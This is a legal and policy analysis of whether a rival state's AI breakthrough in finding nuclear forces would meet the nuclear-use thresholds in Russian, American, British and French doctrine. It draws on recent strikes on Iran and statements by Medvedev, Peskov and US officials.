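The US National Security Strategy of 2002, published a year after the September 11 attacks, said the United States would act "preemptively" if necessary. It argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for anticipatory action, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Gray and RAND both observe that much of what the strategy called preemption was prevention, since the government no longer promised to wait until an attack was imminent. The strategy concerned terrorists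 and "rogue states" seeking weapons of mass destruction, not the deterrence of a nuclear peer. But its reasoning, that a greater danger can justify acting on weaker evidence, could be applied to any capability that was frightening enough.

The United States did not use this idea as its legal justification for invading Iraq in 2003. According to Just Security, it argued that Iraq had breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution. RAND still classifies the invasion as a preventive attack, so a war can be preventive in the military sense even when its legal justification is different.

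Israel went further in June 2025, when it attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. In a statement forwarded to the Security Council in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025), foreign minister Gideon Sa'ar described an "existential and imminent threat" and called the operation the last window of opportunity "to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". In Schmitt's test, the window is for stopping an attack, not the acquisition of a weapon. Sa'ar also cited the danger of imminent missile attacks, and Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel the year before. The Jerusalem Post also quotes Gilad Noam, Israel's deputy attorney-general, describing a threat "that Iran intended to carry out".

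The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the American diplomat Dorothy Shea presented the strikes as collective self-defence of Israel and cited the danger from "a potential nuclear device". Three months earlier, the US Director of National Intelligence had said publicly that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

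On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and both invoked Article 51 (Meletis, *The attack on Iran at the UN*, 2026). The American ambassador, Michael Waltz, argued that any analysis of imminence must take account of Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct" (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, 2026). On this approach, imminence depends more on a government's character than on the timing of an attack. Nuclear rivals could easily make the same argument about each other, since Washington and Moscow both have grievances going back to the 1940s.

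Waltz also called the operation the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict. If that argument held, the attackers would need no new justification for using force. Schmitt and Just Security both reject it when a major attack follows a lull, because the rules on starting to use force are separate from the rules on how to fight. The argument would not help A anyway, because A is not at war with B.

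Other governments objected less in 2025 than in 1981. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, counts statements from the United States, Australia, Germany and France as explicit or implicit support for Israel's claim of self-defence, though none clarified the legal basis. But Marko Milanovic wrote on the blog EJIL: Talk! that the Israeli attack was "almost certainly illegal", and Middle East Eye reports his view that most international lawyers find preventive self-defence untenable. In a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (2025), Iran called the American justification a false pretence of pre-emptive self-defence.

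European governments were less supportive of the war in 2026. According to Just Security, Spain and, at least initially, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in what they considered an illegal war, and several European leaders refused to join it. L'Orient Today reports that Iran's ambassador rejected both "preventive attack" and "imminent threat" as justifications.

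These cases make it easier for a frightened government to call a distant danger imminent, and Just Security predicts that states will see the 2026 war as eroding the prohibition on force. But they are poor precedents for A, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and its attackers did not use any.

### What a nuclear response would have to satisfy

Even if A had a right to use force before B attacked, it would still have to justify using nuclear weapons. Proportionality in self-defence limits a response to what is needed to avert the attack. Schmitt thought Israel's strikes in 2025 met this condition because they concentrated on Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and the commanders who could respond. A would have to explain why it could not take similarly limited action, such as sabotaging B's computers or attacking its sensors and communication links with conventional weapons.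 If any of these would work, a nuclear strike would be neither necessary nor proportionate.

The International Court of Justice accepted that proportionality may not rule out nuclear weapons in every case, but it told states to consider the nature of the weapons and the risk that a nuclear exchange would escalate. Humanitarian law also requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from military targets and avoid causing unnecessary suffering. The Court found nuclear use "scarcely reconcilable" with such requirements. Neutral countries' rights also matter if fallout crosses their borders.

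Britain had argued before the Court that some nuclear attacks would kill comparatively few civilians, such as a low-yield strike on warships on the high seas. The judges replied that no state had specified exactly when a limited strike would be justified, or shown that it would not escalate. They declined to rule on the point.

The nearest equivalent for A would be a low-yield nuclear strike on an isolated data centre in B that is buried too deep for conventional weapons to reach. This is the most defensible nuclear option, but it might achieve little, because B could have copies of the model elsewhere and would still have all its missiles. To be sure of removing the danger, A would have to destroy B's nuclear forces, which is the kind of disarming strike it feared from B. That would mean hitting hundreds of targets and killing a great many people.

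Under the 2004 panel's guidelines for the Security Council, the consequences of acting should also not be likely to be worse than those of not acting. Since a nuclear strike would probably start the war that A fears, A could meet this condition only if it were very confident that B would attack anyway, or that striking first would spare A most of the damage. A's knowledge of B's laboratory is not enough to make it that confident of either.

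## Russia: a list of dangers and a list of conditions

Suppose State A is Russia, and B's AI can probably find Russia's submarines and mobile launchers. The *Fundamentals* that President Putin approved on 19 November 2024 lists, in paragraph 15, the military dangers that Russia wants nuclear deterrence to counter. Paragraphs 18 and 19 set out the conditions under which Russia may use nuclear weapons. B's breakthrough closely resembles some of the dangers but meets none of the conditions.

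### What paragraph 15 covers

The 2024 list has ten entries, four more than the 2020 version. Some concern what a rival owns or is building, including nuclear weapons, missile defences, precision and hypersonic weapons, and strike systems in space. Others concern where a rival puts its forces, such as nuclear weapons in a non-nuclear state or alliance bases moved closer to Russia.

An AI that finds launchers is not a weapon, so it doesn't fit any entry exactly. But a Russian official could reasonably call it a military danger, because it would make the precision weapons in entry (b) far more useful against Russia's nuclear forces. Entry (d), on weapons in space, covers their *sozdaniye*, or creation, as well as their deployment. By that standard, a foreign AI project might count as a danger before the system is fielded.

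The list of dangers also includes things a rival does, such as actions aimed at cutting off part of Russia's territory or at destroying facilities whose loss could cause an environmental or social disaster (presumably dams, chemical plants and nuclear power stations). Trying to destroy a nuclear power station is much more hostile than making a breakthrough in a laboratory. If the document lists even an attempt like that as a danger rather than a condition for nuclear use, it is hard to see how a breakthrough could count as more than a danger. Bombing the station might also meet the condition on conventional aggression, but only because it would be an attack.

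In the Russian Foreign Ministry's translation of paragraph 15, the dangers are to be "neutralized by the implementation of nuclear deterrence". The two paragraphs before it suggest that this is not permission to remove the dangers by force, although the phrase could be read that way. Under paragraph 13, Russia ensures deterrence by having forces that could inflict unacceptable damage and the resolve to use them. Under paragraph 14, deterrence operates in peacetime, when aggression looks close, and during a war until Russia starts to use nuclear weapons. Because deterrence in this sense ends when nuclear use begins, a nuclear strike on B's data centres would not neutralise a danger by deterrence.

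The document provides for milder responses. Paragraph 16 sets the principle that deterrence should adapt to new dangers, which would cover building more launchers or hiding them better. Paragraph 21 allows the President to tell other governments that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons. Such a warning would cause alarm, and the text does not require any of the conditions for use to be met first.

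### Five conditions, and an event in each

Paragraph 18 states Russia's general position, which reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to weapons of mass destruction and certain kinds of conventional aggression. Paragraph 19 lists five specific conditions.

| Condition | What has to happen | Evidence required | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19(a) | Somebody launches ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies | "Reliable data" | How many missiles, and whether they carry nuclear warheads |
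| 19(b) | An adversary uses weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad | None stated | How large the attack must be |
| 19(c) | An adversary's actions affect infrastructure that Russia needs in order to retaliate | None stated | What counts as affecting it |
| 19(d) | Somebody commits aggression against Russia or Belarus with conventional weapons, creating a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity | None stated | What makes a threat critical |
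| 19(e) | Aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar craft take off on a massive scale and cross Russia's border | "Reliable data" | What scale is massive |

Each of these conditions requires someone to have acted. All of them describe attacks, although 19(c) is loose enough to cover some actions that many people would hesitate to call an attack.

The difference between 19(a) and 19(e) reflects how quickly the weapons arrive. For aircraft and cruise missiles, Russia has to wait until they cross its border. For ballistic missiles, which arrive much faster, the launch is enough. Even where Russia would have the least time to react, the drafters set the condition no earlier than the launch.

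The document also has wording for the stages before an attack. Paragraph 14 refers to a "period of immediate threat of aggression", and paragraph 9 mentions states that provide territory or resources for "preparing" aggression. Neither term appears in paragraphs 18 and 19. If Russia had wanted an imminent-attack clause like North Korea's, it could have reused this wording.

A smaller difference in wording supports the same reading. Most entries in paragraph 15 refer to a "potential adversary" (*potentsialnyy protivnik*), while 19(b) and 19(c) refer simply to an "adversary". This suggests that the drafters had in mind a state that had already become hostile. The inference is weak, since the shorter term may only be shorthand, but it fits the rest of paragraph 19.

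### Who or what creates the "critical threat"

The best argument that B's breakthrough meets the conditions would start from the words "critical threat to their sovereignty". If Russia could no longer retaliate, it might have to accept whatever B demanded, which would seriously threaten its sovereignty. A Russian lawyer might argue that the threat matters more than how it came about.

The English translations leave some room for this. In the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's version, paragraph 18 covers aggression "with the use of conventional weapons, posing a critical threat". A reader could take "posing" to describe the weapons, and then ask whether a sufficiently dangerous weapon might pose the threat by existing. The Russian rules this out because the participle *sozdayushchey* ("creating") is feminine and agrees with *agressiya* ("aggression"), not with the neuter *oruzhiye* ("weapon"),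 so the aggression has to create the threat.

The *Fundamentals* do not define aggression. Paragraph 6 lists the generally recognised principles of international law among the document's legal bases, and the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression centres on the use of armed force. Moscow could adopt a looser definition that covers sabotage or economic pressure, but it would still need to show that somebody had used conventional weapons, which B has not done.

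Once somebody has used conventional weapons, the clause is rather broad. The text gives no measure of "critical", and "and (or)" means that a threat to either sovereignty or territorial integrity is enough. B's AI could therefore make an attack seem more serious to Russia, but the attack would still have to come first. Suppose B sinks two Russian submarines with conventional torpedoes. Ordinarily this would be a grave incident that left most of Russia's deterrent intact. If Russia believes that B's AI has also located the other submarines and the mobile launchers, the same two sinkings look like the start of an effort to destroy the whole deterrent, and the threat is much easier to call critical.

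### Interfering with Russia's ability to retaliate

Condition 19(c) is easier to interpret broadly because it mentions no weapon and no particular amount of damage. The Russian text refers to an adversary's *vozdeystviye* (an effect or impact) on critically important state or military facilities "whose disablement would disrupt" the response of the nuclear forces.

Because of its position, the last phrase describes the kind of facility, not the result of the adversary's action. Suppose B jams a radio link that carries launch orders to Russian submarines, and the link recovers after ten minutes. Russia never loses the ability to retaliate, but B has affected a facility whose loss would disrupt retaliation, so on a literal reading the condition is met. Condition 19(d) is stricter because it requires the aggression itself to create a critical threat.

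The word "state" also extends the clause beyond military facilities to government ones, presumably including the places from which a president would order a launch. Attempted decapitation would therefore almost certainly fall under 19(c), whether the attacker used missiles, drones or malware.

Locating a launcher, by contrast, leaves it physically unchanged, whether a satellite photographs the truck that carries it or an AI uses the photographs to predict where the truck will be tomorrow. One could count the change in the launcher's chances of surviving a war as an effect, but then every successful reconnaissance mission against Russian nuclear forces since the 1960s would have had the same effect. A condition that Russia's rivals have met continuously for decades would be useless as a threshold.

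A more worrying feature of 19(c) is that it sets no standard of evidence. The two conditions about launches require "reliable data", but this one doesn't say how Russia should establish that an adversary was responsible. Warning radars and communication links sometimes fail by themselves, and officials who believe that B has an AI able to blind them are more likely to mistake a fault for an attack, particularly during a crisis. The text would still require an action by B, but B's breakthrough could contribute to a mistaken judgement that one had occurred and that Russia's threshold had been met.

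### The balance of forces in the 2014 Military Doctrine

Russia's Military Doctrine of 2014, which covers war in general, comes closer to describing B's breakthrough than the *Fundamentals* do. Its list of external military dangers includes strategic missile defences that undermine global stability and upset the existing balance of nuclear missile forces. The same entry includes the American idea of a "global strike" (the ability to hit distant targets quickly with conventional weapons), plans to put weapons in space, and the deployment of strategic non-nuclear precision weapons.

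The Russian wording about the balance of forces treats a shift in the nuclear balance as a problem in itself. It describes an effect, so it could apply to many technologies. Missile defence upsets the balance by stopping Russian warheads after launch, and B's AI would upset it by helping to destroy them before launch.

It is still only a danger. The 2014 doctrine lists military threats, the more serious category, separately, and the comparable entry on that list requires someone to disrupt Russia's strategic nuclear forces, missile-warning systems or command systems. The clause on nuclear use is narrower still, requiring an attack with weapons of mass destruction or conventional aggression that endangers the existence of the state.

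However, Russia can turn what it lists as a danger or threat into a condition for nuclear use. In 2014 it listed disruption of the strategic nuclear forces as a military threat, and by 2020 it had made something very similar a condition for nuclear use, in what is now 19(c). It could do the same with a capability that upsets the nuclear balance. Paragraph 8 of the *Fundamentals*, which allows for adjustments, is a kind of review clause, much wider in scope than Britain's because it applies to the whole document.

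In 2024 the Russian government lengthened its list of dangers, added a condition about massive air attacks and lowered the threshold for nuclear use in response to conventional aggression. It could also have moved missile defences and space weapons to the list of conditions, but it left them among the dangers.

### How far the threshold fell in 2024

Analysts disagree about how much the 2024 revision changed. Those who think it markedly lowered the threshold can point to several passages. Under the 2020 text, conventional aggression had to threaten the existence of the state, and now it only has to create a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. The same protection applies to Belarus. Condition 19(e) is new, and 19(b) now extends to Russian forces and facilities abroad.

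On this view, the revision also reflects a fear of decapitation. The craft named in 19(e) include cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic vehicles, which an attacker might use for a sudden non-nuclear strike on command posts. Together, 19(c) and 19(e) let Russia respond with nuclear weapons before such an attack succeeds. If both conditions are meant to preserve Russia's ability to retaliate, it seems odd to make Russia wait while B perfects the means to remove it.

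Other analysts read the doctrine as providing only for retaliation. Paragraph 5 calls nuclear use an "extreme and compelled measure", and paragraph 12 says that deterrence should make an adversary understand that retaliation is inevitable if it commits aggression. Even 19(c), the loosest condition, protects the "response actions" of the nuclear forces, which would matter less in a doctrine designed for striking first.

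"Only retaliation" is slightly too strong, because the text allows Russia to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, which would be first use. But the two camps mostly disagree about how severe an attack must be. The revision lowered that threshold, at least on paper, but did not change whether an attack is required at all.

The argument from purpose fails as a reading of the document, because the drafters clearly knew about the weapons that could threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. They named those weapons in paragraph 15 and gave them a different status. The argument does explain why Russian leaders might want to act early after B's breakthrough, and it may well predict how they would feel.

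### Earlier talk of a preventive strike

Senior Russian figures have several times suggested going further than the published text. In a 2009 interview Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of the Security Council, said that the next military doctrine would allow a preventive nuclear strike and would extend nuclear use against conventional aggression to regional and even local wars. The doctrine left out the preventive strike, but given Patrushev's post, his remarks are good evidence that officials were considering it.

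In December 2022, Putin said that the United States had a theory of a preventive strike and was developing a system for a disarming strike, which he described as an attack on command posts with modern weapons. He suggested that Russia should perhaps think about adopting the same approach. He mentioned cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, so he may have had a conventional strike in mind.

He contrasted this with Russia's existing policy of launching its missiles once the early-warning system had detected an attack. He called that a retaliatory strike, even though Russia's missiles would leave before the enemy's had landed, and pointed out the drawback that enemy warheads would still fall on Russian territory. The existing policy is essentially the one in 19(a).

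Putin was therefore describing a preventive strike as an option Russia lacked and might want. Nearly two years later he approved a new version of the *Fundamentals*, which still did not provide for one. He may have changed his mind, or preferred to keep the option in secret plans rather than in the public text.

### Medvedev's reading of the *Fundamentals*

On 23 November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of the Security Council, claimed in an article for the *Moscow Journal of International Law* that the existing text already goes this far. The article, on state sovereignty and nuclear weapons, bases its legal case on the 1996 advisory opinion. Its key sentence appears in *Медведев назвал условие для упреждающего ядерного удара*, a report by Рутковская (2026) for the state news site Vesti. In translation, it says that the *Fundamentals* "in effect" allow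 a preventive nuclear strike when the very existence of the state is under threat, or when Russia has suffered unacceptable damage.

He reaches this conclusion from a scenario in which an adversary creates military threats to Russia, for example through the massed use of non-nuclear air and space weapons capable of causing "technogenic, ecological or social" disasters. He argues that this in effect raises the question of using nuclear weapons pre-emptively. Nearly all of these phrases come from Russian doctrine, but from paragraphs with quite different purposes.

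| Medvedev's wording | Where similar wording appears | Its role there |
|---|---|---|
| Massed use of air and space weapons | 19(e) | A condition for use, which also requires them to cross Russia's border |
| Technogenic, ecological or social disasters | 15(h) | Part of a danger |
| Military threats to Russia | Opening of paragraph 15 | What the dangers may turn into |
| Unacceptable damage | Paragraph 13 | What Russia must be able to inflict on an adversary |
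| The very existence of the state | The 2014 and 2020 texts, but not the 2024 one | The old condition for answering conventional aggression |

So Medvedev partly reads paragraph 15, which lists dangers, as though it were paragraph 19, which lists conditions for nuclear use. He makes the disasters in paragraph 15 part of a case for nuclear use. He also uses "unacceptable damage" to mean damage to Russia, whereas in the *Fundamentals* it is damage that Russia threatens to inflict. The words "preventive" and "pre-emptive" do not appear in the document.

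Medvedev's scenario is less radical than the word "preventive" suggests. In it, an adversary uses weapons against Russia on a massive scale, and paragraphs 18 and 19 already allow for nuclear use in many such cases. A nuclear strike during that attack would be first use, but not preemption or prevention in the usual English sense, because the attack would have begun. Medvedev seems to call the strike preventive because it would come before the enemy had used nuclear weapons, or before a conventional attack had done its full damage.

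The words "for example" pose a risk in a capability case because they make massed attack only one way of creating a military threat, and Medvedev sets no limit on the others. But Russian doctrine defines a military threat as involving a high degree of readiness to use force, and a laboratory result in B would not meet even that standard.

Medvedev also concedes that the current doctrine does not directly provide for preventive use, according to Life.ru's *Ядерный ответ до нападения* (2026). This is compatible with his claim that the *Fundamentals* allow it "in effect", but that claim is his own inference, and a poor one, because so much of it depends on moving phrases from one paragraph to another.

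He also overstates the force of the conditions. The business daily Kommersant's *«Это должны в полной мере осознать все, кто сегодня играет с огнем»* (2026) reports his view that in certain scenarios the head of state is obliged to use nuclear weapons. Paragraph 18 says only that Russia "reserves the right" to use them, and paragraph 19 lists conditions that make their use possible, so neither paragraph creates a duty.

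In 2023 Medvedev's public position was closer to the doctrine of the time. Meduza's *Medvedev calls nuclear bomb the ‘backbone’ of state* (2023) reported his statement that Russia could use nuclear weapons first if aggression threatened the existence of the state. His wording was menacing, but it accurately summarized the 2020 condition on conventional aggression.

### Nuclear weapons for Kyiv

A second claim in the article concerns capabilities more directly. Medvedev writes that if the West supplied nuclear weapons to Ukraine, openly or secretly, this could force Russia to take a pre-emptive decision "to neutralise this danger". The sentence Life.ru quotes does not specify the decision, but Life.ru interprets it as nuclear use, as does Kommersant in a shorter summary, *Медведев назвал условие использования ядерного оружия Россией* (2026).

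Here Medvedev treats a danger as a reason to strike. He uses the word *opasnost*, paragraph 15's term for its entries, and "neutralise" comes from the same paragraph. Entry (e) is the deployment of nuclear weapons on the territory of a non-nuclear state, which describes the Ukrainian case almost exactly. The *Fundamentals* prescribe deterrence in response to that danger, whereas Medvedev suggests a strike before anybody has used the weapons.

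Medvedev had made the threat before. In February 2026, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service alleged that Britain and France intended to provide Ukraine with nuclear weapons. *Medvedev says Russia could use nukes in Ukraine* (Novruz, 2026) reported that he responded by threatening nuclear use against Ukraine and against "supplier countries" that became complicit in a nuclear conflict with Russia. By contrast, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the alleged plans "potentially extremely dangerous" and said that Russia would take them into account in negotiations, according to Novinite's *Medvedev Reissues Nuclear Threats Against Ukraine and Europe on War Anniversary* (2026).

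Of the Russian statements considered here, Medvedev's threat over Kyiv comes closest to saying that a rival's new capability could justify nuclear use without an attack. An analyst could reasonably cite it as evidence that some senior Russians think this way, but applying it directly to B would be a mistake. Ukraine is already at war with Russia and fires conventional weapons into its territory, so Moscow could try to present a strike as a response to continuing aggression that had suddenly become critical. It could not say this about a state it was at peace with. A nuclear warhead is also a finished weapon that Ukraine might be able to use within days, whereas an AI result may take years to turn into a military option.

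### Whose interpretation counts

Medvedev cannot change the threshold by writing an article. Under paragraph 20, the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the President, who also directs policy on nuclear deterrence. Under paragraph 24, the Security Council sets the main directions of military policy on nuclear deterrence. As its deputy chairman, Medvedev may therefore know what the leadership is considering, and his words deserve more attention than a commentator's. They become declaratory policy only if the President or the government adopts them.

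Neither seems to have done so. Peskov had given a much more restrictive account on 1 October, seven weeks before the article appeared. Ведомости's *Песков* (2026) reports him saying that Russia had no intention of using nuclear weapons against European countries because this would contradict its military doctrine. The radio station Говорит Москва's *Песков* (2026) adds that he said Russia's doctrinal documents clearly set out the conditions for use, and that he put the defence of territorial integrity first among them.

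Peskov also simplified, because Russia's doctrine does permit nuclear use against European countries if they attack Russia in the ways that paragraphs 18 and 19 describe. He presumably meant that nuclear use against countries that had not attacked would contradict the text. That is the ordinary reading of the *Fundamentals*, and Medvedev's preventive strike over Kyiv would be very hard to reconcile with it.

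On 5 December Peskov was asked about a *Financial Times* report, citing a former Kremlin official, that Russia intended to use nuclear weapons. He advised going by the statements of serving Kremlin officials, according to РИА Новости's *Песков прокомментировал сообщения о якобы намерении России применить ЯО* (2026). He was not replying to Medvedev, and his advice leaves unclear whether Medvedev's statements count, since Medvedev is a serving official of a council that Putin chairs. Moscow may find this ambiguity useful, because Medvedev can frighten foreign governments with a wider threshold while the Kremlin can still point to the narrower one.

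Putin's own recent language stays closer to the text. As Рутковская notes, he has said that Russia would have to use its whole arsenal if the combined forces of the West committed direct aggression against it. The threat is broad and leaves the choice of weapons open, but Putin made it conditional on aggression.

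## The United States, Britain and France: undefined extreme circumstances

Russia lists its conditions for nuclear use, whereas the United States, Britain and France each publish only a short phrase about "extreme circumstances" and decline to define it. If State A is one of these three, the answer depends mostly on how broadly that phrase can be interpreted.

| Reading question | United States | Britain | France |
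|---|---|---|---|
| What permits nuclear use? | "Extreme circumstances" in which vital interests need defending | "Extreme circumstances of self-defence" | "Extreme circumstances of self-defence", with vital interests as the thing to protect |
| Must an adversary have acted? | The permitting sentence does not require it, but all the official examples of 2018 are attacks | "Self-defence" implies an attack, or at least an imminent one | As for Britain, and the doctrine refers repeatedly to aggression |
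| What evidence is necessary? | No stated standard | No stated standard | No stated standard |
| Who decides? | The President | The Prime Minister | The President, who also decides what the vital interests are |
| What kind of clause is it? | Threat clause | Attack or imminent-attack clause, depending on when self-defence begins | Threat clause, which "self-defence" narrows |

### The American examples are all attacks

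The US Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, published under the first Trump administration, gives the fullest American wording. It says that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, to defend its own vital interests and those of its allies and partners. These circumstances "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilians or infrastructure, on American or allied nuclear forces, on their command and control, or on the systems that detect and assess an incoming attack.

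The examples cover nearly everything that B would hit in a disarming strike, so B could meet the American threshold without using a nuclear weapon. They would clearly cover sinking American missile submarines with conventional torpedoes or blinding the warning satellites with malware. They do not cover finding the submarines, because B would not have attacked anything.

An incident in March 2026 came close to this boundary when drones flown by unidentified operators entered the airspace of Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, home to three squadrons of B-52 strategic bombers, and crossed sensitive parts of the base in waves. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang 2026) recounts the incident alongside Admiral Correll's worry about Ukraine's drone strike on Russian strategic forces in June 2025. Drones that only watch bombers have not attacked a nuclear force, but the same drones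 might well have done so if they had carried explosives. Correll sought protection against the danger, and told Congress that a Pentagon council had endorsed his command's new requirements for dealing with it.

The case for applying the American threshold to a capability rests largely on the words "could include" in the 2018 text, which make attacks one kind of extreme circumstance and allow for others without naming any. The phrase "include, but are not limited to" before the list of attacks lets the government add other kinds of attack, but gives no reason to add something that is not an attack.

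According to Liang, the Biden administration's 2022 review later noted that a nearly simultaneous conflict with two nuclear-armed states "would constitute an extreme circumstance". American officials have therefore used the phrase for a situation as well as for a particular attack, but that situation is a war on two fronts, while B's breakthrough happens in peacetime.

Officials played down the 2018 wording when it appeared. General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it restated the 2010 policy with one added sentence. In a briefing, the US Department of War called the examples a clarification of long-standing policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counted two new sentences and argued that they dramatically changed what counts as "extreme".

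On either account, the change concerned non-nuclear attacks, and nobody claimed that it removed the need for an attack. But the official account is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the government can add a whole class of attack and call it clarification, a later administration could do the same with a rival's disarming capability.

### What the Pentagon wrote about a breakthrough

The 2018 review also describes B's breakthrough almost exactly, seven pages before the declaratory policy. One of its examples of technological uncertainty is a breakthrough that leaves American nuclear forces, or their command and control, "highly vulnerable to attack". According to the review, such a breakthrough would "dramatically affect U.S. nuclear force requirements, policy, and posture".

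"Policy" could include declaratory policy, so Washington might rewrite its threshold after learning what B can do. That would be a new American decision and would not mean that B had met the existing condition. The passage also gives the spread of highly lethal biological weapons as an example, and nobody reads the review as permitting a nuclear strike whenever another country acquires them. The review proposes flexible forces that the United States can modify quickly when the threat changes. It calls this hedging and makes it one of four roles for nuclear weapons.

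The drafters therefore had a disarming breakthrough in mind, yet gave only attacks as examples of extreme circumstances. In Russia's case, a similar omission is strong evidence that a breakthrough alone does not meet the threshold, because the Russian conditions look like a complete list. The evidence is weaker here because the American examples are openly incomplete.

In 2022 the Biden administration removed hedging against an uncertain future from the formal roles of nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* relies on the stockpile, the factories and the scientific base for that hedge. It keeps the phrase "extreme circumstances" and says that nuclear weapons must deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* notes that this covers both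 existing and emerging kinds of non-nuclear attack. An attack guided by a new AI system could qualify.

The 2022 review also separates a capability from its use. It lists among the dangers that rivals are building non-nuclear capabilities "that could be used to conduct strategic attacks", and that advances in cyberspace, space, the air and under the sea could make escalation harder to predict. These concerns still influenced policy. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the administration set a goal of moving towards a "sole purpose" doctrine, under which nuclear weapons would exist only to deter or answer nuclear attack. It held back because rivals had non-nuclear capabilities that could inflict "strategic level damage". Rivals' capabilities were therefore a reason for Washington to keep the option of first use, which falls far short of a reason to use nuclear weapons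 first.

### American policy in late 2026

The second Trump administration has not produced a formal posture review, and Colby told a Senate committee on 3 March 2026 that it would not conduct one. He called the declaratory policy of the first Trump term "very good". Two weeks later Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear deterrence, described a narrower "nuclear strategy review" that would examine how many weapons the United States needs to face Russia and China together, and whether it needs more for regional wars. *Trump's nuclear review* (Creedon, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by former officials and scholars, calls it a "close hold mini review".

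In August, Colby and Correll described declaratory policy as unchanged, and Colby added that the government would not release the review, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). The Arms Control Association (2026) understood both men to be reaffirming that the United States would contemplate first use, in emergencies, in response to non-nuclear strategic attacks. In September the Arms Control Association still described the review as ongoing, and Washington does not appear to have published new declaratory wording since then. The review is meant to inform new employment guidance, and the law requires the government to send Congress a summary of any changes 60 days before they take effect.

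Newer strategy documents add little on this question. At the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the US government named its National Security Strategy and National Defense Strategy as its most recent published policy. The nuclear passage of the National Security Strategy, in the James Martin Center's collection, calls for a "robust, credible, and modern nuclear deterrent" but sets no conditions for using it. A Pentagon statement reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, is closer to B's case. It says the country must never be vulnerable to "nuclear blackmail", which B could attempt without attacking if it had a working disarming capability. But the statement is about which forces the United States should have, and does not authorise their use against a blackmailer.

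It is not quite clear whether "unchanged" refers to the 2022 review, which is the last formal one, or the 2018 policy, which Colby praised. It makes sense to treat the 2022 wording as current and the 2018 examples as a guide to how this administration understands it. The choice makes little difference for B's breakthrough, because both texts use the phrase "extreme circumstances" and neither gives a capability as an example.

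Colby said in August that neither the United States nor China can "absolutely dominate" the other because both have nuclear weapons. A breakthrough that let one country disarm the other would make that false, and the US government might then rewrite its policy in a hurry.

### Britain's "self-defence"

*The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a self-described summary guide from the UK government dated August 2026, contains the latest official British wording. Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", which can include defending its NATO allies. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review has the same formula. The booklet also refers to a "credible and effective response to extreme aggression" and to the consequences of attacking Britain, both of which presuppose an attack.

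The word "coercion" in the booklet could support a wider reading. The booklet lists the deterrent's purposes as preserving peace, deterring aggression and preventing coercion, and London would fear coercion if B could find Britain's submarines. However, stating a purpose does not set a condition for use, and the booklet elsewhere refers to "acts" of aggression and coercion, so B would at least have to make a demand. Even then, Britain would have to show that resisting the demand with nuclear weapons was self-defence, which would be difficult if B had threatened only trade or territory overseas.

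Britain is more exposed to B's breakthrough than the other two, because submarines are its only means of delivering nuclear weapons. The 2025 defence review calls for maintaining four missile submarines, with at least one always on patrol, to guard against "pre-emptive action by potential adversaries". This protects the deterrent only as long as an enemy cannot find the submarine at sea. The review does not suggest using nuclear weapons earlier if an enemy becomes able to do so, though it keeps the whole nuclear posture under constant review in light of what adversaries do.

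British practice also fits a policy of retaliation better than one of striking early. The UK government told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) that its patrolling submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire and do not aim their missiles at any state. This is modest evidence, because a government could shorten that notice in a crisis. But a Prime Minister who learned that B was about to strike would probably need to have raised readiness well beforehand to fire first.

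### France's vital interests

Of the three states, France defines what its deterrent protects most broadly, but it describes what would trigger a nuclear response fairly narrowly. The National Strategic Review of July 2025, also in the James Martin Center's collection, describes deterrence as protecting France against "any state-origin aggression targeting its vital interests", whatever form the aggression takes. France would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, and it rules out using them to conquer, coerce or consolidate a military advantage.

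The French President alone judges what counts as a vital interest, so Macron could plausibly include the survival of France's second-strike capability. Under the written doctrine, a state would still have to commit aggression against that interest to meet the nuclear threshold.

The doctrine on the nuclear warning shot supports the same conclusion. France reserves the option of a single nuclear strike to convince an enemy that the nature of the conflict has changed. The 2025 review presents this option for use against a state that has taken "the risk of attacking France", and gives its aim as making the attacker abandon "ongoing acts of aggression". A frightened government might find a warning shot at B's laboratory useful, but it would fit neither description because B has not attacked.

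The French review also says that having both submarines and aircraft protects the deterrent from "unexpected technological breakthroughs" in air defence, missile defence or submarine detection, which is very close to B's case. France's response is to keep a second type of force that the same breakthrough might not expose, much as American planners in 2018 relied on flexibility.

Macron's speech of 2 March 2026 at the Île Longue submarine base changed France's nuclear forces much more than its threshold for using them. He said France would add warheads and stop publishing figures on its arsenal. He also introduced "forward deterrence", under which France may temporarily deploy nuclear-capable aircraft in allied countries. Macron argued that dispersing the aircraft would complicate an enemy's calculations. It would also give a rival more places to watch and to hit at the same time.

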